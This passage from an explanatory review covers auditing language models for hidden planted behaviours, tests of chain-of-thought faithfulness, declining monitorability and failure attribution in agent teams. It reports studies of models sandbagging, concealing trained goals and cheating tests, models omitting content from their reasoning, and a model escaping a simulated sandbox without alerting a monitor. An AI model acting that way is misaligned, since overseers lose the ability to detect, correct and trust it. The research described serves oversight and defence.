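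The white-box gains are less impressive when compared with one baseline, a program that never uses the model's activations or gradients. It generates 200,000 possible decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and lets the rest vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three groups, about as well as the plain gradient. The program had an advantage because it was built to consider only trees, and the true rule was a tree. Even so, its score shows that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten examples, and some of the gain from gradients may have come from making up for this.

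### Why gradients did better

Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' scores directly, without GPT-5.1, using the five two-valued fields in the car task. Whether the rule used a field explained 56 per cent of the variation in its relevance-propagation score and 19 per cent of the variation in its gradient score. It explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the logit-lens score, while which field it was explained 47 per cent. The autoencoder scores were also almost unrelated to the rule.

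One model recommended every used car and no others. Its autoencoder features included some for a car's condition, but also many for BMWs and vehicle safety. These features showed what information about the car the model represented, but not that condition decided the answer. A gradient measures how the answer responds to each field, which is much closer to what the investigator wants to know.

Using the same tools better improved accuracy only slightly. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 versions but found no new source of information about the rule. The best version raised accuracy on the car task from 80.7 to 82.7 per cent.

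### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, one group trains models with a hidden property and another group tries to find it. The second group often knows much less about what to look for than Pando's investigator, who knows that there is a rule about ten fields. In one 2025 game, the hidden aim was to exploit the biases of reward models, as in Anthropic's later test of natural language autoencoders. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this aim. *Diff Mining* (2026) adds that not every team succeeded, even with tens of researcher-hours.

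Investigators did worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models and asked which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were honest decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagger and accused all three decoys. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

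The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts and responses to prompting revealed little. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of them, but the decoys' habits also triggered the probes. In a second phase, the team could train the models. A single worked example from the right test restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team finished with two of the five models classified correctly. The game involved only one team and too few models to estimate an error rate for any of the methods.

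### Auditing benchmarks with AI investigators

AI investigators can repeat a search hundreds of times, which lets researchers compare tools. AuditBench has 56 versions of the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run and succeeds if any of them is right.

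It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. This tool had a second language model write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall, as in Pando. Steering the models towards honesty made the results worse, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have.

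Autoencoders could, however, be useful in individual cases. With one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder and 15 of 16 with prompting tools. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to the right subject, competitive programming, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never discovered that the model was cheating on its tests. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a tool's low score may partly reflect the investigator's skill. Pando's direct check of the tools' scores avoids this problem.

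AuditBench does not penalise the investigator for wrong guesses, and every model in it has a planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8 per cent of cases that nothing was hidden. Under two other sets of instructions, it did so about half the time. The auditor tended to report a vague aim, such as keeping users engaged, that would fit almost any model.

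The clearest disagreement with Pando comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and found that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped an AI auditor guess it. The tools gave little or no help on the original models, which had no secret, so the information came from the training.

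The two results are compatible if the tools are better at showing which ideas are present than at showing how a model uses them. When the secret is the word "gold", a list of words that includes "gold" nearly gives the answer. In Pando, all ten fields are in every prompt, and the hard part is finding which ones matter. Even with the secrets, prefilling worked better than the tools, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time on two of the three kinds of model. On the third kind, which had a secret word, all the methods struggled when the auditor asked for the word directly.

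### Whether planted behaviour resembles natural behaviour

All these tests assume that a planted behaviour is stored in the model much as a natural one would be, but there is good evidence that it often isn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The difference in activations often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated. AI investigators given this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject as those that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying the details.

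Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces. Cywiński and colleagues had to do the same after white-box tools looked unrealistically good on an earlier version of their secret-word models.

The training method can matter just as much. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit was about equally strong under every method. White-box tools still found the habits much more easily in some models than in others. The habits were often harder to find when the training data was part of the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real quirk would arise. AuditBench shows a similar spread, with an average success rate of 51.3 per cent on its easiest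 type of model and 22.2 per cent on its hardest.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and their rules artificial, but argue that this makes the failures more informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule with named fields is unlikely to work in a real audit. This argument assumes that planted rules are easier to interpret than natural behaviour, but the training may have made them harder for some tools to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the Pando models and found that they had become worse at ordinary conversation. An AI judge could also tell their written reasoning from the original model's about 77 per cent of the time.

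Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability, which suggests that damage to the models had worsened its results, though the evidence is only a correlation. They also found that Pando's scores for single models are unreliable. Five runs of relevance propagation on the same model gave accuracies from 47 to 87 per cent. Averaging over 240 models removes much of this noise from Pando's main results.

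In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models, rather than planting it, and edited prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour.

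Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not improve the predictions. The result is more convincing because all four researchers had helped to develop at least one of these tools. Their explanation is that a planted behaviour shows up as something that doesn't belong in the text, like a secret word nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so the tools have to show that it affected the behaviour. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the link between cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

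Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's published successes with natural language autoencoders, including the Russian replies and the ignored calculator. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess still needs confirming, but these cases do not show that the investigators needed the autoencoder to think of the answer. The experiment did not include gradient methods, so it does not show whether their gains in Pando would carry over to natural behaviour.

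## Tests of a model's own account of its reasoning

Reading the researcher's chain of thought, or asking it why it wrote "Berlin", takes no special tools. In Pando, asking worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the models gave true reasons, but models trained to give false ones misled the investigator. Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model will give true reasons, so people have developed tests for these explanations.

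### Reasoning before an answer and reasons given afterwards

A chain of thought can help cause the answer that follows it, but an explanation the model gives when asked afterwards comes too late to do so. The model writes that explanation as new text. Attention lets it draw on the activations behind the earlier answer, but it may instead write what people usually say in such a case.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research that used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup table.

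*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces such errors to training. Developers reward a chain of thought for leading to the right answer, whether or not the model followed the written steps to reach it.

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other motive.
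- Completeness: the chain includes every important cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning is correct by the standards of the task.

Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, and the prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. If the model copies 32 without saying where it came from, its earlier steps did not produce the answer. Or it might calculate the long side as 16 but then use the correct value, 13, without comment. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is a debatable requirement, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Such a report would be very useful to someone investigating a wrong answer.

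### A hint test in numbers

The most common test plants a cause and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that names a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Berlin".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought for those questions mention the hint.

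Suppose the model switches its answer on 80 of 200 questions, and 20 of those 80 chains mention the professor. The mention rate is 20/80, or 25 per cent. The other 120 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected the answer.

Some of the 80 switches may be due to chance. If the software draws tokens at random, the model might switch to the same option on 8 of the questions when the original prompt is simply repeated without a hint. If none of those 8 chains mentions the professor, 20 of the remaining 72 do, or about 28 per cent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) avoids this problem in its main test by always taking the most probable token.

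Published estimates of how often models acknowledge hints vary widely. According to Barez and colleagues, one group found rates of about 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Another group found 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's special training in reasoning. Because DeepSeek-R1's rate differed between the two studies, a model's rate applies only to the hints and questions used.

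Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, its chain of thought did not mention the hint. Almost none of the chains mentioned the hint when it was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares beside the suggested answer.

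Another language model usually judges whether a chain mentions the hint, and it can be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge's decisions with their own labels. The two agreed 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. These figures would fit a sample of 100 chains in which 16 mention the hint and the judge reports 14, of which 5 are real. The judge's estimate of how often chains mention the hint would be nearly right, even though most of the mentions it reported were wrong. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions did not change when they repeated their later tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

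A mention doesn't prove that the rest of the chain is faithful either. A model may bring up the professor only in a final check, after reaching the answer in some other way.

### Editing the reasoning

Other tests change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues cite a case where researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The model could probably recall the fact without the written step. A changed answer may only mean that the edit confused the model, as removing words from a prompt can.

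Zaman and Srivastava took the reasoning chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to the original answer. In many of their settings, this happened for more than 20 per cent of the chains. The highest share was 60 per cent among the small models and 72 per cent among two larger ones.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also train it to forget one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes when it writes no chain of thought. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains that Zaman and Srivastava could test this way passed. This standard is lenient, since a chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. Gemma 3 did better when they replaced the whole chain and worse when they made it forget single steps, so the choice of test can change which model looks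 more faithful.

They also used causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain of thought. This method combines each version of the prompt with each version of the reasoning. The invented figures below show the probability that the model answers "Berlin" to one question.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
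| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If $p(x,c)$ is the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and chain $c$, and $x_h$ and $c_h$ are the versions with the hint, then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

Here the direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.45, so most of the hint's influence comes through the written reasoning. The two effects need not add up to the total rise of 0.70, because the prompt and the reasoning can reinforce each other.

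Zaman and Srivastava averaged these effects over chains that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. The reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote under a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

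These chains therefore did affect the answers, but they could still mislead a reader. Suppose the professor's opinion made the researcher write an argument about the parliament building in Berlin, and that argument produced the answer "Berlin". The chain would show how the model reached its answer, but not why it had chosen that argument.

### Predicting answers to new questions

An explanation's simulatability is how much it helps people predict a model's behaviour. To measure it, researchers could prepare 100 new versions of the researcher's prompt, some without the page on today's parliament and some with a different year. Two groups of readers would see the original prompt and answer, and one group would also see the explanation. If the group without the explanation predicted 60 of the new answers correctly and the group with it predicted 75, the explanation's simulatability would be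 15 percentage points.

Karvonen and colleagues used much the same design to test interpretability tools. The design suits both kinds of self-explanation and requires no access to the weights, but the result depends on the readers and the new prompts. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still let an observer reproduce the model's prediction. If none of the new prompts adds or removes the hint, the omission will not show up in the readers' scores.

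### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

In a paper first published in July 2025 and since revised, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model without further checks. A model computes many things in parallel, while text presents one line of argument, so the text tends to leave out some of the computation that mattered.

Barez and colleagues also argue that researchers rely too readily on a model's written reasoning. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the methods or safety claims would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37). GPT-4o read only excerpts, though Barez and colleagues added manual checks for the papers in high-stakes fields.

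Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A chain that omits the professor may still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. They also sampled up to 128 chains per question and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that switched to the hinted answer mention it, the estimate for one question is

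$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 reached nearly 90 per cent at $k=16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50. With the other hints, extra chains made little difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that models often leave out the hint for lack of space.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula's value can never fall as $k$ grows. If a model mentions the hint in 13 per cent of its chains, at least one of 16 will mention it about 89 per cent of the time. At a rate of half a per cent, the figure is only 8 per cent. The different curves could therefore reflect only how often models mention each kind of hint. An investigator normally has a single chain from the run that went wrong, so the rate for one chain matters more. The mediation results support their case better.

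In the revised version, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but maintain that any notable degree of it is dangerous.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes proposed, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They expected this to miss some cases and warned that later changes to models could make it less useful. A chain can be useful for monitoring without completely explaining the model's reasoning, as long as it contains enough evidence to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues also recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for monitoring.

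How much a chain of thought can be trusted depends largely on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. Each token passes through a limited number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps a model can do before it has to write something down. On a long calculation, it has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be more faithful on hard tasks for this reason. Recalling where West Germany's parliament sat takes very little computation, so the researcher's chain of thought in the Berlin run is the kind that deserves the least trust.

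A model's account of its reasoning can be inaccurate even on a hard problem, because a hint can remove the need for the calculation. Barez and colleagues cite a trigonometry problem that came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value of 0.8.

### How monitorable current models are

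The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. One way to score a monitor is to multiply the share of bad runs it flags by the share of harmless runs it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of bad runs and 10 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags every run scores zero.

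OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of this kind in December 2025. It reported that reading chains of thought could catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at actions and outputs alone. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, and that more post-training and longer thinking quickly reduced this control.

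By November 2026 the outlook for monitoring chains of thought was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that can make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and following instructions about what the reasoning should contain (controllability).

The ability to work without written reasoning improved as base models, which have had only their initial training on text, got better at predicting text. The usual measure is perplexity,

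$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at every position. Developers try to lower this number because it usually makes models more capable, so they may make models harder to monitor without intending to. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

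OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can reason without writing may still write its reasoning down. It still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

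AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reached a similar conclusion from tests of models before their release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the team expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

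GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, but the difference is large enough that a problem that once forced a model to write down its reasoning may no longer do so. The chain of thought for such a problem is then weaker evidence of how the model solved it.

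Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though doing so over tens of thousands of words was still difficult for them. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

Another test measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from actions alone. AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model from an unnamed developer reached 32 per cent.

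The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. As a share of all runs, it was about 16 per cent. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. It could not read the model's reasoning, so the figure doesn't show how much reading the chain of thought would have helped.

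All these results are harder to interpret because models can be aware that they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, how often it mentions hints in a hint test may differ from how often it does so in ordinary use.

Developers may be able to slow the decline in monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, based on the mutual information between the two. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't trained against one. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose chains of thought other training had made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. But an informative chain can still be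 a poor explanation, since a sentence like "I will answer Berlin" predicts the answer without giving a reason for it.

In their 2025 proposal, Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the proposal, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for such a report to the EU's AI Office.

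### Stated reasons and beliefs in a game between agents

In a team, an agent's decisions also depend on its beliefs about the other agents. The planner may have accepted "Berlin" because it believed the researcher was reliable, and a chain of thought about German history would not reveal this. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to state their beliefs about other players as well as the reasons for their decisions. The agents played Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against simple programs with fixed strategies. In this game, players hold private cards and bet over several rounds as shared cards appear.

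Before each action, the method has the agent write a short reason and fill in a form that commits it to an action and lists what it relied on. The method also records the agent's profile of each opponent, which scores traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance and which the agent updates during the game. Afterwards, another language model and a rule-based program compare these records with the action and with facts from the game, such as the estimated strength of the agent's cards.

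Before any shared cards appeared, most of the stated reasons passed the check. Once shared cards and a longer history of bets were involved, many more of the reasons contained contradictions, implausible justifications or important omissions. The proportion with these flaws did not keep rising in later rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

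The check in the poker test measures consistency more directly than faithfulness. If an agent gives a sensible reason that fits its cards, the explanation can pass even if something else drove the action. An agent that misjudges its cards, gives that misjudgment as its reason and acts on it may fail, although it has described its reasoning accurately. The results are compatible with the finding that written reasoning is more faithful on hard tasks, even though the two seem to conflict, because the test doesn't show whether the agents needed their short written reasons to choose a bet.

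The experiment with beliefs is stronger, because Wang and colleagues changed the beliefs and ran the decision again. They raised or lowered one number in an opponent's profile, kept everything else the same and repeated each condition 50 times per model. Changing aggressiveness altered the action in 26 per cent of cases, and changing risk tolerance altered it in 27 per cent. When the action changed, it did so in the expected direction 89 and 88 per cent of the time, respectively. The agents therefore used the profiles, though the profiles may not contain everything the agents had inferred about their opponents.

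An investigator could do the same with the Berlin team if the planner kept written profiles of its colleagues. Changing the researcher's recorded reliability from high to low and replaying step 5 would show whether the planner's trust had led it to accept the unsourced report. Unlike poker players, the planner and the researcher share a goal, so the effect could differ considerably in size.

Wang and colleagues also tested the language models that served as judges. The table gives the judges' rank correlation with the rule-based program for stated reasons, and with the opponents' actual behaviour for beliefs. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column shows how often a judge could tell whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated a trait.

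| Judge | Stated reasons | Beliefs | Direction of error, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.39 | 0.27 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.12 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 0.72 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 97.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.68 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.29 | 0.63 | 97.8 |

The correlations for stated reasons are modest partly because the rule-based program scored only the action, while the judges also read the explanation. The two judges that agreed most with the program on reasons were the worst at ranking beliefs. All six judges were good at detecting the direction of an error. An investigator could therefore probably use such a judge to detect that the planner had trusted the researcher too much, but the judge's estimate of how much would be far less reliable.

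## Experiments on what made an agent team fail

The user who got "Berlin" will want to know which agent was at fault, and the team's owner will want to know which step to fix. Researchers call identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run "failure attribution". To test a method, they have people label the responsible agent and step in a set of failed runs, then count how often the method picks the same agent and the same step.

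### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition and a benchmark called Who&When. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

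$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the Berlin run, the mistakes at steps 4 and 6 probably both qualify, so the one at step 4 counts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it differently for their benchmark, TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails:

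$$t^*=\min\{\,t:\ \Omega(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=0\ \text{ for every continuation }\tau'\,\}$$

Here $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to step $t$, $\tau'$ is any possible continuation, and $\Omega$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They also count a run as recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching the error, until that agent misses it. The checker's job was to catch false statements, so this rule places the failure at step 6 rather than step 4.

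The formula gives this result only with the rule about roles. With random sampling, the planner could still have written "Bonn" at step 7 by luck, so the formula taken literally would put nearly every failure at the last step. The rule assumes that the checker was able to catch the error. If the scaffold sent the checker only the draft, and the checker's model had not learned the fact, the run had in practice failed at step 4.

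The two benchmarks would therefore mark different answers as correct for the same trace. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) includes both preferences in a prompt, which instructs the model to favour the earliest step when an error spreads through data and to break ties by favouring the first point that blocks recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to blame the first upstream failure that the trace can support, since blaming the last visible error confuses detection with cause. Each convention is reasonable, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the labels follow.

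### Ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model read a trace:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- By halves: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

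The step-by-step method would stop at step 4 of the Berlin run if it recognised the false report, so it would never reach the checker. Stopping there fits Who&When's definition but not TraceElephant's. Searching by halves needs about three decisions for seven steps, but it can't correct a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues added two methods. In the first, an agent skims the outputs of all the steps, then opens the full input and output of any step it selects. The second builds on this search by taking up to three suspect steps from the searching agent and running the system again. When the run reaches a suspect step, the method changes the input to steer that step's agent away from the mistake, then checks whether the next three steps go as expected.

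Some methods use many runs. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, which ranks agents by how their activity differs between successful and failed runs. AgenTracer plants faults in runs and trains a small model to find them. As with model organisms, natural faults may not look like planted ones.

### How often the methods find the right step

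Who&When, from May 2025, has 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. A program assembled most of these systems, and the rest of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The tasks are research questions that require web searches and other tools. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels before they discussed the difficult cases.

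With GPT-4o as the reader, reading all at once was best at naming the agent, at 53.5 per cent, and reading step by step was best at naming the step, at 14.2 per cent. Random guessing finds the right step about 11.6 per cent of the time on the same average, so the best method barely beat it, and reading all at once did worse than guessing, at about 8.7 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent score is more lenient, because an agent can act many times and a method can name the right agent at the wrong step.

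Across the hand-built team's failures, all three methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible, even though most of their answers for individual runs were wrong. An owner could use that result to decide which agent to improve first.

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, as a result, the failure cannot be reliably attributed in at least 21 per cent of the runs. For TraceElephant, published in April 2026, they recorded complete logs of 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, the automatic team builder Captain-Agent, and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o was also given the right answer to the task.

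| What the searching agent had | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Full trace | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Inputs matter because the same output can have different causes. The researcher may have written its false report because it ignored good evidence on the history page, or because the scaffold had cut that page from its input.

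Replay raised the step score by 3 percentage points, or about seven runs out of 220. It covered only the three steps after the change, so it tested whether the team immediately behaved better, not whether the run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose this short window because longer replays pick up more random variation. When the methods were not given the correct answer, the step scores fell to 26.1 per cent for the full trace and 27.6 per cent with replay.

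Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The step score was 8 per cent for decisive steps in the first third of the run and 52 per cent for those in the last third. A bad plan can look sensible until the searches based on it fail.

The reliability of the labels limits how high a score can go. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. They say they divided the traces among three people but don't report how many traces more than one person labelled, so it is hard to tell how precise these figures are.

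### Better methods and newer models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, a method from September 2026, try to separate minor slips from the error that decided the run. A language model lists everything that looks wrong in the trace and draws a graph of which steps depended on which. It then proposes a decisive error, and a second stage examines the steps connected to it. That stage scores step $i$ by

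$$\Delta S_i=S_i-S_{i-1}$$

where $S_i$ is how similar the final answer would be to the correct one if the first $i$ steps were corrected. The step with the largest gain is the strongest suspect.

Averaged over six models, the method found the right step in 44.8 per cent of the Who&When runs from automatically built teams and 20.7 per cent of those from the hand-built team. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 32.3 and 16.7 per cent. The second stage accounts for a small part of the gain and raises the computing time from about 32 to 300 seconds per run.

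A language model simulates these corrections without rerunning the agents. It leaves the later steps unchanged and predicts the outcome. For the Berlin run, it would have to predict the outcome when the researcher reports "Bonn" but the planner still drafts "Berlin". The method also requires the correct answer, which someone investigating a real incident may not have.

Newer models have raised the scores more than this. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 5 read each Who&When trace all at once, without being given the correct answer, and found the step that caused the failure in 46.4 per cent of the runs from automatically built teams. A year earlier, GPT-4o found it in 13.5 per cent in the same setting. With a graph of how the steps influenced each other, Opus 5 reached 55.2 per cent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 reached 54.0 per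 cent with the same graph, so a good method can make up for much of the difference between models. On the hand-built team's longer runs, Opus 5 scored only 22.4 per cent without the graph and 29.3 per cent with it.

*CatchBench* (2026) reports similar results from a test that cut each step to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45 per cent of failed runs. Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, named it in 45 to 50 per cent over repeated runs of the test.

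### Replaying a run to its end

A method that only reads the trace can identify a suspected error but can't confirm that it was decisive. An error is decisive if correcting it would make the run succeed, so the test is to correct the step and rerun. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to failed Magentic-One runs. The system splits a run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and identifies a suspected error in each attempt. It then goes back to that point, rewrites the plan or an instruction, and lets the team run to the end three times.

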